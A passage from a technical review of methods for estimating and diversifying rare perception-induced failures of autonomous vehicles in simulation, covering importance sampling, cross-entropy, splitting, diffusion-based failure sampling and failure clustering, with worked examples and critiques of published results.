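Gaussian splatting made camera rendering fast, but Chen and colleagues point out that its basic form assumes the whole image is captured from one point at one moment. That assumption fails for a spinning lidar, which measures each direction at a slightly different time. Their method divides the scene into small cubes, which the renderer can project onto an image or trace with individual beams. It trains in under 30 minutes and renders more than 50 camera images or 600 lidar scans per second. At those speeds, rendering would no longer be the main obstacle to a search with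 thousands of runs.

Pedestrians and cyclists remain difficult to rebuild because their bodies change shape as they move. In *URL-Sim*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that earlier Gaussian lidar simulators dealt mostly with rigid vehicles. *URL-Sim* attaches each pedestrian's Gaussians to a jointed body model and uses a neural network to learn how cyclists change shape. Lidar points are too sparse to determine a pedestrian's pose reliably, so the first estimate comes from camera images.

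Rebuilt scenes could also extend the rain tests that Delecki and colleagues ran on recorded drives. LISA, the rain model they used, needs only the distance and reflectivity of each lidar point, and a renderer can supply the distance and estimate the returned intensity. Adaptive stress testing could then add rain to each rendered scan and show whether a lost track leads to a crash.

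## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

A search that returns failing runs doesn't show how often the car would fail. The most direct way to find out is to draw N disturbance sequences at random from the disturbance model p(x), simulate each one and count the failures:

estimate = failed runs / N

If the true failure probability, P(fail), is μ, the typical error of this estimate as a share of μ is about

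relative error ≈ 1/√(Nμ)

A tester can expect to see Nμ failures in N runs, so a hundred failures give a relative error of about 10 percent, and ten thousand give 1 percent. If μ is 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10 percent requires 10⁸ runs. At 30 seconds per run, as in Bernhard's simulations, those runs would take one computer 95 years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the tests from a proposal distribution q(x), in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all sequences that end in failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

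μ = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of p(x)/q(x) over draws from q, with runs that don't fail counting as 0. A tester can therefore simulate N draws from q, add up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failed runs and divide by N. If q produces a sequence 1,000 times as often as p does, each failure from that sequence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failing sequence that p can.

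The best possible proposal is the failure distribution, which contains only the failing sequences in their original proportions:

q*(x) = p(x)/μ if x ends in failure, and 0 otherwise

Every weight then equals μ, so a single run gives the exact answer. In the earlier example with six disturbance sequences, this proposal would draw the low-sun failure 40 percent of the time and the spray failure 35 percent, and every failure would have a weight of 0.02. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that using this distribution requires already knowing μ. Practical methods search for a proposal close to it.

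### An example with three missed frames

Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle in three particular frames. It misses each one with probability 0.01, independently of the others, so μ is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. If the tester raises the probability of a miss to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

(0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶

On average, an eighth of the runs crash, each with a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the expected estimate is 10⁻⁶, the true crash probability. Because all crashes have the same weight, the estimate varies only with the number of crashes, and its relative error is √(7/N) for N runs. A relative error of 10 percent takes about 700 runs, compared with 10⁸ under ordinary random sampling.

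Suppose the detector can also place the obstacle in the neighbouring lane with probability 10⁻⁵, and that this error always causes a crash. The true failure probability rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the proposal changes only the probability of misses, the new error stays as rare as before and has a 99.3 percent chance of never occurring in 700 runs. In that case, the tester sees about 88 crashes with equal weights and reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, give or take 10 percent, which is one eleventh of the true value.

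The importance sampling estimate is still correct on average. The second error occurs in about one experiment in 143, and the estimate is then, on average, about 130 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a tester who runs the experiment once will probably get an underestimate.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that the same thing happens in a simple continuous case. A single disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the disturbance is above an upper limit or below a lower one. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on the upper limit. With limits of 4 and −3, for instance, the estimate settles at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, although the true probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³. The error calculated from the sample is small because almost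 every draw lands near the upper limit.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, but centring the proposal on that failure doesn't solve the problem if there are failures elsewhere. Arief and colleagues show that a mixture works under certain conditions if it has a component for the most likely failure in each region, but a tester may not know all the regions. In a NASA poster, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino suggest building the proposal from the whole policy a reinforcement learning agent has learned. This can cover more than one failing path, but if the agent has learned only one kind of crash, the estimate may still leave out the others.

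### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know in advance which disturbances cause failures, so they have to learn the proposal. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the probability of a miss in each frame, and start close to p.
2. Simulate a batch of runs and rank them by robustness.
3. Keep the worst few percent, whether or not they failed. O'Kelly and colleagues recommend between 1 and 20 percent.
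4. Adjust the parameters to make the kept runs as likely as possible, counting each run according to its weight p(x)/q(x).
5. Repeat with the new proposal until all the kept runs are failures. Then simulate a fresh batch and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

In the three-frame example, about 30 of the first 1,000 runs contain at least one miss. In those 30 runs, the detector misses about 34 percent of frames, so the new miss probability is 0.34. In the second round, nearly 40 of 1,000 runs crash because the detector misses all three frames. Fitting the proposal to these crashes raises the miss probability to 1, which gives the failure distribution after only 2,000 runs. But those runs would probably not include an obstacle in the wrong lane, so the method would provide no information about the second failure.

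### Splitting and bridge sampling

Splitting breaks an improbable event into a chain of more probable ones. For the gap between two vehicles, the chain might be

P(gap < 2 m) = P(gap < 10 m) × P(gap < 6 m | gap < 10 m) × P(gap < 2 m | gap < 6 m)

Six factors of 0.1 are enough to reach 10⁻⁶. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use a version that chooses the levels as it goes:

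1. Draw N runs from p and rank them by safety.
2. Discard the safest ones, for example 90 percent. The remaining share, 0.1, is the first factor, and the cut-off is the first level.
3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the remaining ones.
4. Change the copies at random in a series of steps. Reject any change that takes a run back above the level, and accept changes to less probable sequences less often. The copies then follow p within the dangerous region.
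5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, and multiply the factors.

Splitting doesn't need a formula for the proposal distribution, and its advantage over random sampling grows as failures get rarer. But each change in step 4 requires another simulation, which *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) considers intractable for slow simulators. Splitting can also miss a kind of failure if none of the early runs lead towards it and the random changes don't reach it later. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to traffic rules written in temporal logic.

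Bridge sampling replaces the hard cut-offs with a gradual penalty. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the density of a run at distance d from failure by exp(−βd) and leaves the density of failing runs unchanged. With β = 1 per metre, a run that misses failure by 2 metres keeps 14 percent of its density. Raising β in stages turns p into the failure distribution.

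If Z is the total density left at each stage, then

μ = Z₁/Z₀ × Z₂/Z₁ × … × Z_K/Z_(K−1) × share of failures in the last stage

Bridge sampling estimates each ratio using runs from both neighbouring stages. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two stages' reduced densities, it divides the average of √(ρ₂/ρ₁) over runs from the first stage by the average of √(ρ₁/ρ₂) over runs from the second. This works well only if the stages overlap. Sinha and colleagues increase the overlap with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between a complicated distribution and a simple one. They also move runs towards failure using gradients, which come from a surrogate if the simulator provides none.

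### Early tests

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned driving policies among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One policy relied mainly on lidar, and the other also used camera images. The search varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and the behaviour of the other drivers. For the camera policy, the cross-entropy method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. At the strictest threshold, it estimated the probability of a dangerous run as (5.9 ± 1.8) × 10⁻⁵ from 50,000 runs, while random sampling gave (11.3 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁵.

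These figures leave out the runs needed to learn the proposal. Learning took only 20,000 runs for the camera policy, so the method still had an advantage. For the lidar policy, learning took 500,000 runs and the final estimate another 100,000. At the strictest threshold, the method's standard error was 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Judging by the result for 1.3 million random runs, 600,000 random runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly half as large.

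Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with varying weather and traffic. About one 10-second run in 10,000 came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, which they convert to one such event per 1,250 miles. Direct sunlight and heavy rain made the vision system uncertain about lane boundaries and vehicles ahead. In one crash, the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner didn't account for this and accelerated into the car. The simulation had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, so the real system might have avoided some of the crashes. Splitting reduced the variance of the probability estimate by up to a factor of 10 for the rarest events, but random sampling was more efficient for events with a probability above about 10⁻³.

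Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. The networks had almost the same average score, but one failed badly in about 25 of every million runs and the other in about 10. With equal numbers of simulations, random sampling and splitting both had typical errors of 90 percent or more, while bridge sampling had typical errors of 48 percent for the first network and 35 percent for the second.

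### A crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied importance sampling directly to perception errors. In their CARLA simulation, one car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind. The front car brakes abruptly, and the following car makes an emergency stop if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. Each run has 100 time steps of 0.05 seconds.

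The detector was YOLOv3, trained on KITTI, a public collection of real traffic images. Innes and Ramamoorthy used its results on 37,498 obstacles in KITTI to train a perception error model, a small neural network that predicts the probability that YOLOv3 will detect an obstacle. They used this model instead of running YOLOv3 on simulated images. Its 14 inputs describe the obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. The model separated detected from missed obstacles only moderately well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

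A second small network served as the proposal and set the probability of a detection based on the distance between the cars. The researchers trained it with the cross-entropy method in ten rounds of 100 runs. The weights of long sequences can differ so much that a few runs dominate the training, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.1 during training and used the unmodified weights in the final estimate. For comparison, they tried a fixed proposal with a 50% chance of detecting the car ahead at every distance.

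| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed proposal | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed proposal | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The random runs show only that the crash probability is probably below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The fixed proposal caused the most crashes, but it also produced many missed detections at distances where they made no difference. Its crashes were therefore about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than those from the learned proposal. Under the learned proposal, the other car was detected at least 98 percent of the time at safe distances and missed more often only where braking mattered.

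The learned proposal's standard error was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate gives at best the order of magnitude. Two other ways of measuring robustness gave 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody can check the result by random sampling, because getting the relative error down to 10 percent would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

The estimate is also implausibly low for real roads. At that rate, a fleet that met this situation a billion times a day would crash about once in 550 years. The estimate comes from multiplying the error model's probabilities frame by frame, which is valid only if errors in different frames are independent given the 14 modelled variables. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection but aren't among those variables.

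Suppose low sun affects one drive in a thousand, the detector then misses the object in 90 percent of frames, and eight misses in a row cause a crash. Low sun alone contributes at least 0.001 × 0.9⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴, to the crash probability. That is nearly a hundred billion times the published estimate, even though low sun raises the overall miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. More runs wouldn't correct the estimate because the mistake is in p(x), not in the sampling.

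### Hundreds of disturbances

Innes and Ramamoorthy's proposal distribution depends on the current situation, so it doesn't have to describe a whole sequence at once. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops the same idea for long runs and reports more accurate estimates than existing methods on four systems. When each simulation takes a lot of computing time, a surrogate model can help choose the proposal, as in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026).

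Other methods fit one distribution to the whole sequence, often a Gaussian mixture, which combines several normal distributions. With 202 disturbances, each component needs more than 20,000 numbers to describe how the disturbances vary together. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, reduce this by letting each component vary mainly along eight directions learned from the data. They compared both kinds of mixture using the cross-entropy method, with 50 trials per system. The table gives the average error and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between trials in percentage points:

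| System | True failure probability | Ordinary mixture | Low-rank mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function, 60 disturbances | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | −99.9% ± 0.2 | +0.1% ± 2.7 |
| Oscillator, 200 disturbances | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ | −99.9% ± 0.0 | +0.4% ± 3.1 |
| F-16 fighter jet, 202 disturbances | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | −99.9% ± 0.0 | −49.2% ± 62.4 |

In the F-16 test, drifting sensors mislead a system meant to pull the aircraft out of a dive. The aircraft can hit the ground or stall, but the ordinary mixtures produced only stalls. Their estimates were almost identical in every trial, so a tester who didn't know the true probability might have trusted them. The low-rank mixtures produced both kinds of failure. Even so, random sampling with the same 69,000 runs would have had a relative error of only about 15 percent.

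Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train a normalizing flow on simulated outcomes and then search its latent space, where the outcomes follow a normal distribution. For a racing car taking a corner, this reduced the variation between trials from 66 percentage points to 1, with an average error of −4 percent. In another F-16 test, however, the estimates were 61 percent too low and varied by only 0.1 percentage points between trials. The method counts an outcome as a failure if it falls inside an ellipsoid around representative failures, so a badly fitting ellipsoid or flow could cause the same error every time. Training the flow for this test took a million simulated runs, and counting the failures in that many random runs would have given a relative error of about 1.5 percent.

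### Checking the weights

Testers can use the weights to check whether an estimate depends on only a few runs. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failed run. For 100 failures with equal weights, it is 100. If one failure has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that run.

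This check is useful for proposals like the one that detected the car half the time. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that a few crashes with large weights dominated that proposal's estimates. The standard error over ten repetitions was only 18 percent, but the estimate was about 10³³ times lower than the one from the learned proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of language models, calls the underlying problem under-coverage, meaning the proposal gives too little probability to failures that are relatively likely under the original distribution.

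However, the effective sample size can't reveal a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. In the three-frame example, all 88 crashes have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 88, the best possible value. Checking that the weights of all runs, including those without a crash, average about 1 doesn't help either, because the missing failure accounts for only 0.00001 of that average. Repeating the experiment with different starting proposals helps only if one of them leads to the missing failure.

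### Upper bounds

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights by drawing some runs from the original distribution. With probability α a run comes from the learned distribution, and otherwise it comes from p. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and with confidence 1 − β the true failure probability satisfies

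μ ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where m is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. In a test on a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138. The standard method, based on counting failures in random runs, gave 0.0143.

This guarantee holds even if the learned distribution misses a kind of failure, but it is weak for rare failures. With 700 runs, α = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is about 0.025. A tester in the three-frame example therefore could not guarantee a crash probability below 2.5 percent. Reducing that term to 10⁻⁵ would take about 1.7 million runs, whereas 300,000 random runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 10⁻⁵.

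Arief and colleagues obtain upper bounds on the probability of rarer failures by assuming that if a disturbance causes a failure, any more extreme disturbance does too. They train a classifier to mark a region that must contain every failure if the assumption holds, and then estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Perception failures don't always satisfy this assumption. For example, most of Bernhard's left-turn failures needed the sun to be just above the horizon rather than below it.

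## Are the failures found different from one another?

Of the 91 failures that evolutionary search found in Bernhard's left-turn scenario, 80 occurred with the sun at the same height. Fixing that one problem would probably have removed most of the failures. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how much is wrong with a car or how well a search has worked.

The 2025 review by Li and colleagues describes a similar case. DoppelTest, a tool that fills a simulated road with cars all driven by copies of the same software, generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in an accident. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 differed from those only in objects that didn't affect how the tested car should drive. The review attributes this count to *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), but the first version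 of that paper doesn't list DoppelTest among its references, so the count is hard to check.

The tool's developers found plenty of repetition themselves. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues ran DoppelTest on Apollo and sorted the results by hand. The 123 violations for which Apollo was responsible came from 8 types of bug, and the three most common types accounted for 93 of them. The 83 collisions in this total came from only five types. (DoppelTest gives each car the true positions of the others, so none of these failures is perception-induced, but the counting problem is the same.)

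For comparison, Huai and colleagues also ran random tests for 240 hours, in which other vehicles drove at constant speed and ignored the traffic around them. These tests produced 1,109 collisions, about nine times as many as DoppelTest's 123 violations. None of the collisions was Apollo's fault, and in 1,097 of them another vehicle rear-ended the car Apollo was driving.

The number of failures found also depends on how closely the tests are spaced. In 2024, Li and colleagues recorded 667 software failures in 2,688 lane-change tests of Apollo. Most of them occurred in groups of tests with neighbouring starting distances, so testing more closely spaced distances would raise the number without exposing a new weakness.

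### What makes two failures the same?

Suppose the car in the braking example crashes in three runs. In run A, low sun hides the obstacle for the first 14 frames, and a blue car is parked across the road. Run B is identical except that the parked car is red. In run C, spray from a truck hides the obstacle for the same 14 frames. Whether these are one, two or three failures depends on what one compares:

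| Compared by | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Different | Different |
| Trajectory | Same | Same |
| Cause | Same | Different |
| Repair: better detection in low sun | Removes both | Removes only A |
| Repair: lower speed | Removes both | Removes both |

Failures are easiest to compare by their inputs, because no one has to interpret the run. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) counts two violations of the same type as unique if at least a chosen percentage of the scenario's changeable fields differ. But if a scenario has 20 such fields and the threshold is 10 percent, changing the colour and position of one irrelevant car is enough to make a failure unique. By that rule, many of DoppelTest's 48 repeats could count as unique.

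One remedy is to remove irrelevant objects before comparing failures. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that critical situations at a merge or crossing need only two other vehicles, one arriving on a conflicting path and one ahead of the car beyond the conflict point. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that aims to include only the vehicles needed to trigger a failure. On the paper's test roads, most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four vehicles, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight.

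Comparing trajectories also ignores the parked car. *Dynasto* (2026) describes each failure by the relative position and speed of the two vehicles over the last eight time steps before the collision, which gives 24 numbers. It treats two failures as duplicates if their numbers are close enough, with a threshold chosen using about 100 hand-sorted cases. This works well for finding different kinds of crash, but it would merge runs A and C, even though low sun and spray are different triggering conditions.

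Tracing each failure to its cause avoids this mistake but takes much more work. *DriveFuzz* (2022) followed data and decisions through the software, component by component, and traced the misbehaviour it had found to 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program and 3 in the simulator itself. A trained detector usually has no faulty line of code, so the cause of a perception failure has to be something like a triggering condition or a gap in the training data.

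The most practical way to group failures is to fix one and rerun all the others. Those that disappear probably belong in the same group as the one that was fixed. However, the grouping depends on the repair engineers choose. Lowering the vehicle's speed prevents the failures in both run A and run C, even though the detector still has the two weaknesses that caused them. Retraining can also change a network's output on unrelated images, so a failure may disappear by chance.

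Grouping perception-induced failures by cause is the most useful approach, because ISO 21448 requires engineers to find those causes. Grouping by trajectory is a reasonable first filter, as long as engineers don't mistake the number of groups for the number of weaknesses.

### Why searches repeat themselves

Searches often keep returning variations of one failure and miss the others, a problem called mode collapse. In adaptive stress testing, this happens because the reward is higher for more likely failures. If a low-sun failure scores −20 and a spray failure scores −22, an agent that has found both still scores highest by causing the low-sun failure every time.

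The cross-entropy method can collapse onto one type of failure for a different reason. It fits a simple distribution to the worst runs in each batch and samples the next batch from it. If 27 of the 30 worst runs involve low sun and 3 involve spray, the next batch will contain mostly low-sun runs, and the batch after that may contain no spray failures.

A direct remedy is to reward dissimilarity. For a failing run, the score might become

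log p(x) + λ × d(x)

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest failure already found and λ sets the weight of variety. If the spray failure lies at a distance of 5 from the low-sun failure and λ is 1, it scores −22 + 5 = −17, which beats another low-sun failure at −20. But if λ is 10, it scores 28, while a far less likely failure with a log-probability of −60 and a distance of 10 scores 40. Too much weight on variety therefore leads the agent to strange failures that no car will ever meet. The distance measure matters too, because an agent that can collect the bonus by changing the colour of a parked car will probably do so.

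*BehAVExplor* (2023) chooses its next tests based on both how varied the behaviour is and how close it comes to a violation. The violations it found were sorted by hand into eight kinds of collision and four kinds of illegal line crossing.

### Filling a grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity search gives variety a fixed structure. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of behaviour. For the braking car, one axis could be the time the obstacle goes undetected and the other the car's speed at the closest point. The search then works as follows:

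1. Divide each axis into bands, such as ten bands of undetected time and ten of speed.
2. Simulate some random tests and place each one in the cell that matches what happened. If two tests land in the same cell, keep the one with the lower robustness.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, make a small change to its test and simulate the result.
4. Find the cell for the new run. Store the run if the cell is empty or if its robustness is lower than that of the stored run.
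5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The search compares a new run only with runs in its own cell, so one severe failure can't displace all the others. It also keeps a harmless run in an unusual cell, and a small change to that run may later produce a failure that a search for low robustness alone would have missed.

The number of cells that contain a failure is a better measure than the number of failures, because a thousand copies in one cell count only once. But it depends on the choice of axes. Failures caused by low sun and by spray would share a cell in the grid above if both hid the obstacle for equally long. Adding axes for sun height and rain would separate them, but the grid grows quickly. With ten bands per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million, which is far too many for a simulator that takes 30 seconds per run. An empty cell is also ambiguous, because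 the behaviour may be impossible or the search may not have reached it yet.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) needs no grid. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained a diffusion model to imitate the whole failure distribution. The model turns random noise into a disturbance sequence instead of a picture, and it takes the desired robustness as an input. Training proceeds in rounds:

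1. Draw a batch of disturbance sequences from the disturbance model p(x), simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Train the diffusion model on these pairs of sequence and robustness.
3. Set a threshold that separates the least safe share of the batch, such as the lowest 30 or 50 percent, from the rest.
4. Generate new sequences with the model, using desired robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
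5. Simulate the new sequences, record the robustness they actually reach, and add them to the stored data.
6. Lower the threshold and retrain the model on the stored sequences that fall below it.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the threshold reaches failure.

The simulations in step 5 correct the model, which often misses the requested robustness at first. A diffusion model can also represent several separate groups of sequences, which a single normal distribution can't do. Unlike importance sampling, the training doesn't weight runs by p(x)/q(x), so nothing guarantees that the generated failures occur in the right proportions, and experiments have to check this.

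To measure coverage, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures of each system by random sampling and drew a neighbourhood around each one, extending to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. A second measure, density, is high when the generated failures lie where true failures are common. A search that finds one realistic failure and repeats it can therefore have high density but coverage close to zero.

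The table shows the two hardest systems, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 fighter jet that must avoid the ground, both misled by errors in their observations. Each method had the same number of simulations:

| System | Method | Runs that failed after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
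| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.34 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but covered only 3 percent of the true failures. Constant errors make the lander drift to one side or the other, which gives two main groups of failures. A method that missed one group could still cover about 50 percent, so adaptive stress testing must have covered very little of any group it found. Low coverage matters less for this method because it is designed to find the single most likely failure, not a representative sample.

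Measuring coverage takes a lot of computation. The lander fails about once in two million runs, and collecting its true failures took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. Testers can use the measure to compare methods on problems that are quick to simulate, but not on a driving system whose failures they can't find by random sampling.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* presents a later version of the method, which generates errors in the perceived position and speed of another car at an intersection and works for any starting positions of the two cars. When the other car came from the south, 707 million random runs contained 1,028 failures. The diffusion model's runs failed 21 percent of the time and covered 80 percent of the true failures, while the cross-entropy method found none.

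The results for the other directions were weaker. For cars from the north, the diffusion model's failure rate after 90 hours of training was 0.5 percent, only about six times that of random sampling. The cross-entropy method reached 1.3 percent but covered 48 percent of the true failures, compared with 90 percent for the diffusion model. This suggests a trade-off between failure rate and coverage, because a sampler that produces many kinds of failure will also produce more runs that come close to failure without failing. For cars from the west, the diffusion model covered only 43 percent, so more than half of the true failures had no generated failure near them.

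### A commercial truck planner

Most of these methods had been tested only on simple driving models. In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* reported tests of adaptive stress testing (AST) and DiFS on the driving software of Torc Robotics, a company that develops autonomous trucks. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the search adds an error to that vehicle's perceived position, and a run counts as a failure if the truck and the vehicle collide.

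The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Their standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 metres along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 metres across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and about 0.23 metres across it. With these random errors, a simple driver model crashed in 40.1 percent of runs, but Torc's planner never crashed.

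AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs before the final comparison:

| | Random sampling | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs after training | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of a failure | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | none | $0.023 | $0.518 |

None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which suggests, with 95 percent confidence, that the planner fails in less than about 0.15 percent of runs under this noise. Both searches therefore found failures that random sampling would have taken a long time to find. AST's collisions were more violent, with an average squared impact speed of 165 compared with 115 for DiFS.

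The failure rate of 94.6 percent depends heavily on AST's settings. In preliminary tests with 300 training runs each, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the failure rate from 96 to 3 percent. Lowering the penalty for ending without a collision from 10,000 to 500 cut the failure rate to 45 percent, but the failures AST did find were more likely to occur.

Judging by log-probability, DiFS appears to have found likelier failures, but runs of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Each run's log-probability is a sum with one term per time step, and it stops at the collision. For the vehicle 50 metres ahead, ordinary noise lowers the total by about 2 per step, so a collision 100 steps later scores about 200 lower even if nothing unusual happened in between. The researchers also describe DiFS's failures as about as likely as random runs, but the random runs never ended early,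 so their totals cover the whole simulation.

The cost per collision is hard to interpret if the collisions resemble each other. AST's 300 runs cost about $6.60, and the researchers report that its failures all followed a similar pattern. DiFS's 300 runs cost about $4.70 and produced nine collisions. If those nine include at least two distinct kinds, DiFS was cheaper per kind of failure. The researchers describe its failures as more diverse, but they analyzed failure patterns only in AST's collisions, and nine cases are too few to be sure.

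They also checked whether the truck could have avoided DiFS's nine collisions. Four would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², so they count those as unavoidable and attribute the other five to the planner. But on average the required braking exceeded this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented some of those four too.

### Principal components and regenerated failures

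Each of AST's failures is a long list of position errors, which is hard to read. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways in which a set of lists differ. Suppose three failing runs have leftward errors, in metres over three frames, of (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6). Their average is (0, 2, 4), and they differ from it only by multiples of (0, 1, 2). One number per run, −1, 0 or 1, is then enough to recover every list:

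errors = average + z × component

Describing actual failures takes several components, and the more of the variation the first few account for, the more similar the failures are. In 300 failures from the trained AST agent, the errors across the road followed a consistent pattern. The errors along the road varied much more, and their first three components accounted for only 40 percent of the variation.

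The researchers then grouped the failures with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. They identified three clusters and converted each back into a sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they applied these sequences to the truck, it collided in every scenario they tried. In a related test, they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or farther away, and the trained AST agent caused a collision in all 200 runs.

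Finding three clusters is consistent with the collapse to one pattern, because K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, even from a single cloud of points. The three clusters may be variants of the same failure, with similar errors across the road and different errors along it.

The researchers also conclude that errors along the road matter more for the outcome, because they vary more, but this doesn't follow. PCA measures how failures differ from one another, so an error required for every failure would vary little and look unimportant. By the researchers' own account, the collision requires a leftward error, which is an error across the road.

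The regenerated sequences also revealed a flaw in AST. The agent added an unnecessary error to the right before the necessary leftward error. The disturbance model is centred on zero, so an unnecessary error in either direction lowers the likelihood. AST's average of −2,870 therefore probably understates how likely a collision of this kind is. Engineers could test this by setting the rightward errors to zero and rerunning the simulation. If the truck still collides, they have a simpler and likelier version of the failure.

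### Choosing features and clusters

A clustering method's groups depend on the features it uses. *scenoRITA* (2021) removes duplicate collisions using eight features from the moment the collision begins. These are enough to separate a rear-end crash from a side impact, but they are recorded too late for perception failures, because the detector may have recovered by then. Useful features would include when the detector lost the object, for how long, and the light and weather at that time.

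The scale of each feature also matters. If one feature is the sun's height in degrees and another is the length of a detection gap in seconds, a difference of 10 degrees outweighs a difference of 2 seconds, even though the gap may determine whether the car crashes. Rescaling all features to the same range avoids this problem but gives an irrelevant feature as much influence as an important one.

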